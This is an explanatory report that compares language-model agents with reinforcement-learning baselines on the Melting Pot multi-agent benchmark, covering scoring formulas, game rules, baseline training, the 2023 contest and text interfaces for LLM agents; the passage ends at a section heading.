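# Language-model agents and reinforcement-learning baselines on Melting Pot: how the scores compare

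## What Melting Pot tests and how an agent is scored

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games that measures how well artificial agents do alongside players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with over 80 tests as a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and more than 250 tests, and published scores for several learning algorithms. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built around a language model in four of those games and reported that it earned higher rewards than the learned agents in three of them. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the rewards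 count and which players the agents faced.

### Substrates, scenarios and the score

Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical game without any particular players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. The background population is a set of ready-made co-players that comes with the test. The agents under test fill the remaining player slots and form the focal population, which may consist of a single agent.

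Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by almost any method, but never against the background population. In the cooking game, for example, a focal agent usually knows the kitchen very well before the test but has never played with the other cook. Leibo and colleagues liken the background population to the test images in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, which a classifier must not see during training. The tests are also zero-shot, meaning that agents do not learn once a scenario begins.

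Agapiou and colleagues trained some background players with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with an altered reward. A penalty for attacking, for example, produced pacifists. Where no single reward function described the behaviour they wanted, they trained a network to pursue simple goals on command and wrote a short script to switch between the goals when certain events occurred. In one game, this produced a bot that cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

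Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return:

focal per-capita return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

Here m is the number of focal players and Rᵢ is focal player i's expected total reward over one episode, which is one full play of the game. Experimenters estimate Rᵢ by averaging over repeated episodes. Suppose five focal agents collect 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 apples in a game that pays 1 per apple. The score is 20, whatever the background players collected. It would also be 20 if each focal agent had collected 20 apples, because the score doesn't depend on how the focal agents divide the reward. A total over all players would not work across the suite, since in a zero-sum game (one where each gain is another player's loss) that total is always zero. Agapiou and colleagues suggest tracking the background players' return as a secondary measure, which would reveal focal agents that do well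 at the background players' expense.

A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber background players. Most encounters are then between agents from the same population, and the scenario tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode the background players are the majority, and a focal agent has to work out their conventions and either follow or exploit them. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for both modes with a maker of self-driving cars, who cannot know in advance whether the company's cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. A high resident score can come largely from how focal agents treat each other, while a lone visitor's score depends entirely on how it interacts with strangers and the map. Two-player games have one player of each kind, so neither label applies and the score is the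 focal agent's own reward.

### Learned policies and language-model agents

A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of the game and is never told the rules. It observes, acts and collects rewards, while a training algorithm adjusts the weights of its neural network (the numbers that determine its output) to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their learners for a billion steps, with the game shown as a small colour image. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has seen so far into its next move. The weights stay fixed at test time.

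A language-model agent is a program that describes the game to a language model in text and turns the model's replies into game actions. The model was trained on large amounts of text and needs no practice in the game. Cross and colleagues write the rules into the prompt, including the payoff matrix, along with a record of what the agent has seen and the duels it has fought. The model replies with a plan, such as a coordinate to walk to, and hand-written code works out the steps.

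Although their weights are frozen, the networks that Agapiou and colleagues trained carry a memory through the episode, so the same network can act differently with different co-players. But they must learn any such response in training. Leibo and colleagues write that a population can only be expected to do well if its members, while playing each other, explored behaviour similar to that of the background players. A learner whose partners all switched unpredictably between rock, paper and scissors had no reason to learn how to exploit somebody who always plays rock. Conversely, a policy that works very well against a fixed set of co-players can become useless when those players change. Training in a group is also difficult because every learner's partners change while it learns.

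The language model's weights are also fixed, but the text it receives changes during an episode. The agent can respond to a stranger by drawing a conclusion from the record of earlier encounters. The game scores test whether that conclusion is right and whether the agent can act on it quickly enough.

### Running with Scissors

Running with Scissors in the Matrix belongs to a family of games that settle encounters with a payoff matrix from game theory. Players walk around a walled map and pick up three types of resource, which stand for rock, paper and scissors. Everyone starts with one of each. Any player can start a duel by hitting another with a beam, and the two players' inventories determine the reward for both. Players can see only their own inventory.

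The payoffs for pure choices are those of the children's game, scaled to 10:

| Own choice | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Paper | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Scissors | −10 | +10 | 0 |

Inventories are rarely pure, so the game treats each one as a mixture. It divides every count by the inventory's total, which gives a set of weights that add up to 1, and then averages the payoffs over both sets of weights:

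r = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ · Aᵢⱼ · wⱼ

In this formula v is the player's own set of weights, w is the opponent's and A is the payoff table.

Suppose a player with one rock, five paper and one scissors, written (1, 5, 1), meets an opponent with (5, 1, 1), so each holds 7 items. Against this opponent, pure rock would earn (0 × 5 − 10 × 1 + 10 × 1) / 7 = 0. Pure paper would earn (10 × 5 + 0 × 1 − 10 × 1) / 7 = 40/7, and pure scissors would lose the same amount. Weighting these results by the player's own inventory gives the player a reward of 1/7 × 0 + 5/7 × 40/7 − 1/7 × 40/7 = 160/49, or about 3.27. The opponent receives about −3.27.

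That is a clear win and still only a third of the nominal 10, because the leftover resources on both sides dilute it. If the player holds k of the winning type, the opponent holds n of the type it beats, and both hold one of everything else, the sum simplifies to

r = 10 × (k − 1)/(k + 2) × (n − 1)/(n + 2)

The opponent's inventory therefore limits the reward as much as the player's own. A player with five of the right resource earns 3.57 from an opponent who holds six of the wrong one, but only 1.43 from an opponent who holds two. This matters because some of the background bots collect a single resource before they duel and others collect five. Cross and colleagues tell their language model that rewards of 3 to 5, positive or negative, are large.

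A player can also use the formula to estimate its opponent's inventory from its own reward. For example, a player who held (3, 1, 1) and received −2.29 can infer that the opponent probably had about five paper. An agent that never sees its opponent's inventory can do this after each duel if it knows the payoff table or has learned something equivalent.

An episode score in this game depends on wins minus losses. Each duel is worth 3.27, so a score of 50 means the agent won about 15 more duels than it lost (50 / 3.27 ≈ 15.3). Different numbers of duels can produce the same score. An agent that won all 15 of its duels would score about 50, and so would one that won 33 and lost 17. Agapiou and colleagues expect trained agents to fit more than 50 duels into an episode of the two-player game, and winning 50 would earn about 163. The language-model agent of Cross and colleagues scores roughly 50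 against several opponents, which shows that it usually picks the right counter but earns far less than a fast and accurate player could. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from an even record or from never dueling.

Episode length also affects the score, because longer episodes leave room for more duels. The game runs for at least 1,000 steps and then has a one-in-ten chance of ending after every further 100, so it lasts about 2,000 steps on average. Cross and colleagues normalise their rewards for length, and several of their plots use 1,200 steps as the standard. At that length, a score of 50 is about one net win every 78 steps.

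In the two-player version, called Repeated, both players leave the map for 5 steps after a duel and come back with one of each resource. The agent sees only a five-by-five window of the map. In some of the nine scenarios, the opponent always makes the same choice, and the agent only has to notice this and keep playing the counter. In others, the opponent changes its choice after one or two duels. The hardest opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice. If the agent plays rock, this opponent plays paper next, so the agent should follow with scissors, then paper, then rock again. An agent that keeps making the same choice loses to this opponent in every duel after the first.

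The eight-player version, Arena, puts one focal agent among seven bots on a larger map, so all its scenarios are in visitor mode. The payoffs are the same, but the agent can now choose whom to fight, so it helps to remember what each bot plays. This matters most in the mixed populations. In one, two thirds of the bots play rock and the rest switch to scissors after two duels, so an agent that has collected paper to beat the majority will lose to the bots that switched. After each duel, both players sit out for 50 steps instead of 5. Fewer than 20 duels therefore fit into 1,000 steps, and at 3.27 per duel the maximum reward is around 65. A score of 25 in Arena is thus a much better result than 25 in the two-player game.

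### Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix

The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma works in the same way, with two types of resource that stand for cooperating and defecting. The payoffs to a player are:

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators earn more than two defectors. The mixing rule again makes the payoffs less extreme. If each player holds five of the chosen resource and one of the other, each gets 2.81 when both cooperate and 1.47 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets 4.03 and the cooperator gets 0.69.

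None of these rewards is negative, so every duel adds to an agent's score. In Running with Scissors, by contrast, extra duels help only an agent that wins more than it loses. Forty rounds of mutual defection are worth about 59 and twenty rounds of mutual cooperation about 56, so an agent that gathers resources efficiently can outscore one that understands its partner better but spends longer walking.

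Agapiou and colleagues supply ten scenarios. Some partners always cooperate and others always defect, and the best reply to either is to defect. Grim reciprocators cooperate until the focal player has defected once (or twice, in a more lenient version), then defect for the rest of the episode. Tit-for-tat partners copy the focal player's last choice, and in one scenario they also occasionally defect unprovoked. Two other partners start by defecting and switch to tit-for-tat only if the focal player punishes them by defecting back.

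The agent doesn't know which of these partners it has met, and finding out can lower its score. A single trial defection is the right opening against an unconditional cooperator, but it makes the stricter grim reciprocator defect for the rest of the episode. With tit-for-tat, it can start a cycle in which the two players take turns defecting until one of them responds to a defection by cooperating.

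### Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric

Two cooks make tomato soup in a kitchen split into halves with no passage between them. A cook carries tomatoes to a cooking pot, waits for the soup to cook, puts it in a dish and takes it to a delivery point. In one half, the delivery point is near the pots and the tomatoes are far away, and in the other half it's the reverse. Each cook can do every step alone, but the two work faster when one keeps the pots full and the other serves the soup.

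Only the partner differs between the three scenarios. In the first, the partner is a skilled cook that does one share of the work well and relies on the focal agent for the rest. The second uses the same bots from earlier in their training, so the partner is less dependable. In the third, the partner never moves, so the focal agent has to notice that no help is coming and complete the whole recipe itself. If it does only its usual half of the work, it will deliver nothing.

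### Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest players eat apples for a reward of 1 each, and eaten apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many others remain nearby. Agapiou and colleagues give the chance of regrowth per step as a function of the number of apples within a distance of 2 (the average waits follow from the chances, if the neighbourhood stays as it is):

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
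|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Apples regrow five times more slowly with two other apples nearby than with three. If players strip a patch bare and no other apples are in range, it doesn't grow back during that episode. A player alone on the map would have no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode was nearly over, but when others are present, a player who leaves it risks losing it to someone else. Players also have a beam that temporarily removes any player it hits.

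The basic version, Open, has two scenarios, both in resident mode, with five focal agents and two background bots. The bots harvest without restraint in both scenarios but use the beam in only one, where they attack the focal agents with it. Two other versions put apples in rooms that one player (Closed) or two players together (Partnership) can defend.

The score is the number of apples per focal agent. In Open, restraint alone is not enough for a high score, because the two bots can eat whatever the focal agents leave to regrow. In the solution Agapiou and colleagues describe, the focal agents harvest sparingly and use the beam on any bot that comes too close to a patch.

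## The published reinforcement-learning baselines and how they were obtained

Agapiou and colleagues trained three kinds of reinforcement learner on every Melting Pot game: an actor-critic baseline (ACB), V-MPO and OPRE. They also trained variants that share their rewards. As reference points, they used a random agent and exploiters, which are trained on the test itself. Cross and colleagues took only the OPRE scores and trained one more learner themselves, PPO. Averaged over the suite, OPRE ranked behind ACB and V-MPO, so an agent that beats OPRE has not necessarily beaten the best published learner.

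### Three learning algorithms

The three learners use almost the same neural network. Two convolutional layers detect local patterns in the image of the game, two layers of 64 units combine them, and an LSTM memory of 128 units carries information from one step to the next. The image is normally 88 by 88 pixels and covers 11 by 11 squares of the map, at 8 pixels per square. In two-player Running with Scissors, it covers only 5 by 5 squares and is 40 by 40 pixels.

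ACB is the simplest of the three. Its network has two outputs: the actor gives a probability for each possible move, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current position. After each move, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected. In its basic one-step form, the comparison is

advantage = r + γ · V(new position) − V(old position)

Here r is the reward for the move, V is the critic's prediction, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic predicted 5 before the move, the move brought no reward, and the critic predicts 7 after it. With the discount of 0.99 that Agapiou and colleagues used, the advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 7 − 5 = 1.93. Because the advantage is positive, training makes that move more likely in similar positions; a negative advantage would make it less likely.

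In Commons Harvest, with a discount of 0.99 per step, an apple that regrows in 40 steps is worth about two thirds as much as an apple now, and one that regrows in 200 steps is worth about 13% as much. A learner with this discount therefore gains little from sparing a patch that is already thin.

Agapiou and colleagues added two components to the basic method. PopArt rescales the critic's predictions so the same settings work in games with very different reward sizes. Contrastive predictive coding, an auxiliary task, trains the memory to distinguish nearby moments in an episode.

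V-MPO differs from ACB only in how it uses advantages to update the network. It gives more weight to moves with better results, fits the policy to the reweighted moves, and limits how far the new policy can differ from the old one.

OPRE, short for "options as responses", splits each decision in two. A high-level part chooses one of 16 options, which are learned styles of play, and a low-level part picks moves to suit that option. During training, the critic also receives the opponents' observations, so it can learn which option works against an opponent that is, say, collecting rock. The actor chooses from its own observations alone, both during and after training, and a penalty during training pulls its choice towards the critic's.

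This design came from an earlier, single-opponent version of Running with Scissors. For games with more players, Agapiou and colleagues averaged the information about all co-players before passing it to the critic. In an eight-player game, averaging blends a rock collector and a scissors collector into one summary, and they suspect that this hurt OPRE's performance.

The ranking of the three learners is not very stable. In the 2021 results of Leibo and colleagues, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and the actor-critic method last. The actor-critic method came first in the results of Agapiou and colleagues, who think this is mainly because they gave it PopArt, which V-MPO already had. They also write that they did not tune any of the learners carefully and that the scores show roughly what off-the-shelf methods achieve.

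### Sharing the reward

In the standard version, each learner maximises its own reward. Agapiou and colleagues also trained prosocial variants, which share reward among players during training and so maximise the group's average return.

Sharing rewards removes the incentive to gain at another player's expense, but it makes learning harder. An agent that does nothing is still rewarded when its partners do well, and the benefit of an agent's good move is mixed with the effects of everyone else's moves. Leibo and colleagues had already found that maximising collective reward often produced policies that performed less well with unfamiliar players.

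The prosocial variants did worse than the self-interested learners overall, but they did best in Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest. In these games, self-interested learners can easily settle into mutual defection or strip the map of apples. The strongest published baseline for Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore probably a prosocial learner, and Cross and colleagues do not include one.

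### From training population to test

Agapiou and colleagues ran training three times for every learning method and game. A run normally contained as many agents as the game has players, so eight for the Arena version of Running with Scissors and seven for Commons Harvest: Open. Runs on the two-player matrix games contained five agents instead. Each agent had its own network and trained for a billion steps.

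In every training episode, agents were drawn for the player slots without replacement, so no agent ever played against a copy of itself. The cooking game had only two agents for its two slots, so each agent trained with the same partner throughout, while each agent in the two-player matrix games had four possible opponents.

At test time, the focal players were instead drawn with replacement, so one agent could fill several slots. In Commons Harvest: Open, with seven trained agents and five focal slots, about 85% of episodes contain at least one duplicate. Leibo and colleagues explain that independent draws are meant to penalise populations that depend on a fixed division of labour. For example, if one agent has learned to guard the apples and another to eat them, a test episode may contain several guards and no eater.

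Training also made it harder for the learners to use memories from far back in an episode. Agapiou and colleagues cut each episode into pieces of 100 steps, and errors in one piece are normally not used to directly correct what a network stored in an earlier one. If an episode of 2,000 steps holds 50 duels, each piece covers two or three. A learner could still carry older information in its memory, but it had less help in learning that a duel from several hundred steps ago was worth remembering.

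### The PPO baseline of Cross and colleagues

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, also uses an actor and a critic. Its main feature is a cap on how much a batch of experience can change the policy. For each recorded move, the algorithm computes the ratio

ρ = new probability of the move / old probability of the move

and maximises the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, where A is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a good move that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. This prevents a few lucky episodes from overturning everything the policy has learned.

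PPO has no component for modelling other players, so whatever it learns about reacting to them has to come from its general network and the variety of partners in training. Cross and colleagues trained it in "a population of models with the same parameters". The phrase could mean that the agents share one set of weights, in which case every partner is a copy of the learner, or that separate networks share their settings, in which case partners can develop different habits.

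A fully shared network is a common choice in this field. Google DeepMind's official *Melting Pot* code repository includes an example script that trains PPO this way, with a warning that the examples aren't advice on how to get good scores.

### The raw scores

Agapiou and colleagues published the returns of ACB, V-MPO, OPRE and the prosocial variants as learning curves, with one plot for each scenario, and the repository links to a notebook with the evaluation results. Cross and colleagues give the OPRE averages as numbers next to those of their own PPO agents:

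| Game and co-players | OPRE | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Running with Scissors** | | |
| Two players, mean of 9 scenarios | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Eight players, mean of 8 scenarios | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric** | | |
| Skilled partner | 21.5 | 244.0 |
| Semi-skilled partner | 36.6 | 86.0 |
| Partner that never moves | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, two players** | | |
| Either a cooperator or a defector | 67.2 | 20.7 |
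| Cooperator | 102.5 | 40.0 |
| Defector | 34.5 | 9.1 |
| Grim reciprocator | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| Grim reciprocator, two strikes | 38.1 | 16.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 47.8 | 17.3 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 38.3 | 8.8 |
| Defector that turns to tit-for-tat | 38.7 | 8.1 |
| Defector that turns to noisy tit-for-tat | 46.7 | 15.1 |

Averaging across scenarios loses very little information in Running with Scissors. OPRE scores between −0.6 and 0.7 in all 17 scenarios and PPO between −4.2 and 1.7, while a single clear win gives a reward of about 3.3. Adding ACB and V-MPO would make little difference, because Agapiou and colleagues report that all their learners scored close to random in this game and in Collaborative Cooking.

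In the cooking game, OPRE scores 62.0 with the motionless partner, with a standard error of 62.0. When no score can be negative, the two numbers are equal only if a single run or episode earned everything and the others earned nothing. If the standard error was calculated across the three training runs, one population earned about 186 and the other two never delivered any soup. PPO, by contrast, does fairly well with a skilled partner but earns zero in every episode with the motionless one, presumably because it has learned only half of the job.

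OPRE's scores in Prisoner's Dilemma look like those of an agent that nearly always defects. Dividing its score against the defector by 1.47, the payoff for mutual defection in the earlier example, gives about 23 duels. Dividing its score against the cooperator by 4.03, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, gives about 25. Over 24 duels with a grim reciprocator, an agent that gained from one betrayal and then met mutual defection would score 4.03 + 23 × 1.47 = 37.8. OPRE scored 36.3 against the grim reciprocator and 37.4 against tit-for-tat, where the same calculation applies.

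The close fit doesn't prove that each agent defects, because a population average can hide differences between agents. The baseline also leaves room for improvement, since twenty-four rounds of mutual cooperation with a grim reciprocator would yield about 67, nearly twice OPRE's score. OPRE's high overall score in this game comes mostly from collecting resources quickly and exploiting the partners that allow it. It outscores PPO against the unconditional defector only because it fits in more duels, not because it adapts to its partner.

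### Turning returns into scores between 0 and 1

A return of 60 would be excellent in one game and terrible in another, so Agapiou and colleagues also publish a normalised score for each scenario:

normalised score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

The worst and best returns come from the agents being compared, so the worst agent always gets 0 and the best gets 1. The random agent, which picks each move with equal probability, was meant to mark the bottom, and an exploiter was meant to mark the top. An exploiter is a self-interested ACB or OPRE learner that trains for a billion steps against the scenario's background players.

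Suppose the random agent earns 10 in a cooking scenario, the exploiter earns 210 and a population-trained learner earns 60. The learner's normalised score is (60 − 10) / (210 − 10) = 0.25. A reader needs both bounds to recover the original return from this score, as 10 + 0.25 × 200 = 60. Readers cannot convert a normalised average over several scenarios back to returns without the individual scores.

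The method works badly when the exploiter fails. If every agent in a Running with Scissors scenario scored between −0.3 and 0.2, the one at 0.2 would receive a perfect 1.0, although its lead over the worst agent would be less than a sixth of the reward for winning a duel. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look artificially high in such cases and list the scenarios where the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

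That list includes the first five scenarios of two-player Running with Scissors, at least for the ACB exploiter. An OPRE exploiter replaced it and did very well, so the OPRE architecture can win these duels when it practises against the actual opponents. The same architecture scores zero after training in a population, which suggests that it lacked suitable training partners in this game, not that the network is too small or too slow to play well.

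In the cooking game, even the exploiter did no better than random after a billion steps of practice with the partner that never moves. That partner is entirely predictable, so the difficulty here is probably learning the recipe. A cook must complete a long chain of steps before receiving any reward, and an agent that starts with random moves will rarely do so by accident. A language-model agent that reads the recipe in its prompt doesn't face this obstacle.

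Random play can also distort the bottom of the scale. Agapiou and colleagues found that when playing alongside skilled bots in Collaborative Cooking, the random agent outscored every learner because it stayed out of the bots' way, while the learners interfered with them. In Coins, which is not one of the four games discussed here, the random agent scored so far below zero that learners which never cooperated still looked good after normalisation.

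### The 2023 contest

The next large test of these baselines was a public contest in 2023, with more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries and results. The contest used four games: the eight-player version of Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms. AIcrowd hosted the contest and asked each team for one population per game. The organisers ranked the teams by focal per-capita return, normalised with the best and worst baseline scores from the 2022 report as the bounds, so a score above 1.0 means that a team beat the best of those baselines.

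In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents, and 8 of those teams scored above 1.0 on 22 public scenarios. For the final ranking, 23 teams entered agents in 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission, and 8 teams scored above 1.0. The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped, so their order is unlikely to be due to chance.

The contestants had advantages that the 2022 learners lacked. They had the code of the background players in the public scenarios and could use those scenarios for any purpose, including training. They could also test their agents for ten days on 12 of the 51 final scenarios and adjust the agents based on the scores. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than intended. Eight teams beat the baselines, which is progress by the contest's standards, but part of the gain may come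 from better knowledge of the tests.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training a policy. The rules included functions to tell the team's agents from background players and to keep those agents away from places where an enemy could hit them. A breadth-first search, which checks all routes in order of length, found the shortest path around obstacles. The team watched its agents play and changed the rules when it found weaknesses. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to the simplicity of the games' own rules, which a programmer can understand and exploit directly.

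Several learning-based entries also beat the baselines, mostly by improving known methods. One combined PPO with PopArt and a distributed training system, and added extra rewards for useful behaviour such as cleaning the river in Clean Up. Another built on the actor-critic methods of the 2022 report and shared weights across its agents. A third trained its agents on the sum of everyone's rewards and used a value decomposition network to estimate how much each agent contributed. This addresses the prosocial baselines' difficulty with shared rewards. Its developers added background players to two of the games after agents trained without competitors learned bad habits.

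The overall ranking is a poor guide to performance in Prisoner's Dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues estimated ability profiles for eight of the teams with a statistical model that predicts results from what each scenario demands. The winner had the lowest estimated ability of the eight in Prisoner's Dilemma, although it was very good at visiting unfamiliar groups, defending itself and adapting to change. The top two teams excelled in some games and did very badly in others, but could still finish on top because teams were ranked by average score.

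Focal agents also often earned high returns at the expense of background players. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then divided the land between them. The hard-coded entries showed this pattern more strongly than the learned ones. Trivedi and colleagues had expected contestants to submit learners that would not exploit the difference between their own group and background players, but a programmer could write that difference into a hard-coded agent's rules.

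The winning entry used good path-finding and a few sensible rules, with no language model, and beat every published learner on average across four games. Language-model agents on Melting Pot also rely on hand-written path-finding, so when one of them beats OPRE or PPO, that code may account for part of its lead.

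## Turning the game into text and actions a language model can use

Melting Pot outputs an image and requires one move at every step, while a language model takes in and produces text. Cross and colleagues wrote code to connect the two in Running with Scissors, Prisoner's Dilemma and Collaborative Cooking. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues did the same for Commons Harvest, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024). Both groups had to decide which observations, memories and rules to give the model, and how much of the walking and aiming to leave to ordinary code.

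### From image to text

Cross and colleagues' code cuts an image of the whole map into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, each covering one square. It compares each patch with reference patches that the researchers labelled by hand to identify the square as a player, a resource, a wall or empty space. The reference patches have to cover every direction a player can face and every hat colour a player can wear. The language model therefore doesn't have to interpret images, whereas a reinforcement learner has to learn which pixels matter.

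The code then discards everything outside the agent's view. In the two-player matrix games, the five-by-five window reaches three squares ahead, one behind and two to each side, so an agent sees different squares when it turns. The larger window in Arena also extends further ahead than behind.

Cross and colleagues tried several ways of describing the game in text and had the best results with a list of coordinates for each type of object. For example, (13, 10) and (14, 11) after the label for yellow boxes are the positions of two yellow boxes, and an empty list after the label for blue boxes means none are in view. The text also gives the agent's position, the direction it is facing and its inventory.

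Mosquera and colleagues began with a grid of symbols, one for each square. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble interpreting it and reasoning about where things were. One likely reason is that a model receives the grid as one long string, in which a square and the square below it are a whole row apart. Coordinates show directly that (9, 20) and (10, 20) are neighbours.

The researchers replaced the grid with a sentence for each object, such as "Observed an apple at position [9, 20]. This apple belongs to tree 6." A "tree" is a connected patch of apples and the grass on which they regrow. Another sentence gives the number of apples left on the visible part of a tree, so the model doesn't have to count them or work out which ones belong together. The count is useful because eating the last apple of a patch destroys the patch. Further sentences report events, such as a named player taking an apple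 or a new apple growing.

Both groups say they chose their format from experience, and they give no scores for the formats they rejected. They also used models from 2023, and some newer ones handle symbol grids better. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine language models on maps of 19 by 21 typed characters. Each move revealed the five-by-five area around the agent, and the model had to choose every move itself. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-5, reliably reached the goal on all three maps, though by longer routes than necessary. Ordinary instruction-following models were inconsistent. Some models tended to move up or right and walked in loops.

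These maps were simpler than a Melting Pot game because they had no other players or moving objects. The results suggest that a strong reasoning model could now work from a symbol grid but would waste steps if it had to find its own routes.

### What the agent remembers

The Prisoner's Dilemma map measures 23 by 15 squares, and a five-by-five window shows about 7% of it. An agent that forgot everything outside the window would have to search for resources again after every duel. Cross and colleagues therefore store each object with its coordinates and the step at which the agent last saw it, for example a yellow box at (13, 3) at step 1087. They warn the model in the prompt that entries may be out of date, because the other player may have taken the box since. A separate list records the agent's inventory and reward in each duel, and the part of the agent that infers strategies uses this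 list.

The agents of Mosquera and colleagues sort their observations by distance and pass on only the nearest ten. After each turn, they save a longer account in a database: the last action, the changes since then, the reward, the agent's position and its current view. The code retrieves old memories based on how relevant they are to the question and how recent they are. After every 30 observations, or about three rounds of play, the model writes three questions about them, looks up related memories and stores three conclusions.

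Adding more history to the prompt can also do harm. Sandfuchs and colleagues show their models only the current map and the previous one, because longer series of maps distracted the models and sent them in circles. This loses little information, since squares stay on the map once the agent has seen them. The lists used by Cross and colleagues are also compact, because they hold coordinates and step numbers instead of a series of complete views.

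### Rules in the prompt

Cross and colleagues' prompt for Running with Scissors includes the payoff matrix, the choice each colour stands for, and the formula for mixed inventories. It also advises the agent to collect four to six boxes of one colour and then seek a duel and, in Arena, not to wait in the middle of the map for someone to come by.

According to some of this text, the opponents almost always collect only one type of resource before a duel. The instructions for forming a theory about an opponent include a note that it may play the same choice every time and isn't necessarily a smart agent that adapts. The sample answer is a theory that the opponent always plays scissors. The model isn't told which bot it has met, but these hints describe several of the test opponents quite well.

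The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt includes a less obvious consequence of the mixing rule, which is that when both players cooperate, the one with more cooperation resources earns less. It also includes an instruction to consider how the model's choices will affect the partner's later behaviour. The Collaborative Cooking prompt gives the whole recipe, including the three tomatoes each soup needs and the reward of 20 for delivering it. It also includes the rules that a cook can hold only one item at a time and must pick up a dish before collecting the soup.

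Mosquera and colleagues give their agents much less help. In the prompt, they tell agents that an apple is worth 1, that the chance of regrowth depends on the number of apples within a distance of 2, and that grass with no apples in range disappears. They don't give the regrowth rates or explain whether more nearby apples make regrowth more likely. An agent can infer from the disappearing grass that it should spare the last apple, but it can't know how sharply regrowth slows before that point, so it has no clear reason to stop harvesting earlier. They also don't mention bots or recommend a strategy.

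### From instructions to moves

At each step, a player in the matrix games can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire its beam or do nothing. In Cross and colleagues' agent, the language model writes a short list of instructions, usually three to six, and hand-written code called the action planner converts them into these actions.

| Instruction | Games | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
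| move_to(start, target) | All | Walks to the target |
| fire_at(target) | Running with Scissors, Prisoner's Dilemma | Stays near the target and fires at the opponent when it is within range |
| interact(target) | Collaborative Cooking | Walks to an object and uses it, for example to pick up a tomato or deliver soup |
| wait(target) | Collaborative Cooking | Waits for the pot at the target to finish cooking |

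These instructions leave the model with very little to control. With fire_at, the code turns the agent towards the opponent and fires when the beam can reach it. If the opponent is out of sight, the agent keeps turning clockwise until the opponent appears. In the kitchen, one cook can make and deliver a soup alone with nine interact instructions and a wait. The cook uses six of them to fetch three tomatoes and put them in the pot, and the other three to take a dish, fill it and deliver it.

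For move_to, the planner uses A*, a standard method for finding short routes. A* examines squares in order of

f = steps taken so far + estimated steps still to go

On a grid, the estimate is usually the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and the target. This never overstates the remaining distance, so the route A* returns is a shortest one.

In these games, a player picks up any resource it walks over, so the shortest route can be a bad one. The planner always treats walls as obstacles, and at first it treats other resources as obstacles too. If that leaves no route to the target, it prefers routes that cross only resources of the target's type.

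Suppose the agent is at (10, 5) and wants a yellow box (rock) at (13, 5), but a purple box (paper) is in between at (12, 5). The direct route takes three steps and picks up the purple box. Going around it through the next row takes five. With five rock, one paper and one scissors, the agent would earn 3.27 from an opponent with five scissors and one of each other type. If it picked up a second paper on the direct route, it would earn only 2.14, about a third less.

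Mosquera and colleagues use a similar set of instructions: go to a position, explore towards a position, stay put, or immobilise a named player at a position. They prompt the model to write down any opportunities and threats, its options and their consequences before it chooses. GPT-4 makes this choice, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 handles most of the other tasks.

Without this kind of code, a weak model may not be able to play at all. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter model choose single moves in Cleanup, where players clean a river with a beam. At the start of one episode, the agent faced west and all the visible dirt lay to the north, but the model fired the beam. Over 5,250 decisions, it fired 95.8% of the time and did nothing the rest of the time, so it never turned, and it earned no reward.

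Mao and Perrault then replaced the single moves with a menu of short tasks, based largely on the instructions of Mosquera and colleagues, and had a path-finding program carry them out. The menu lists only tasks that are possible at that moment, so it leaves out eating an apple when no apple is in view. Even with the menu, the same small model scored close to zero in two of three games until the researchers trained it further. GPT-4 is a far stronger model and might do better with single moves. Cross and colleagues don't report results for their agent without the planner, so it's unclear how much of the agent's score depends on the planner.

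### How often the model decides

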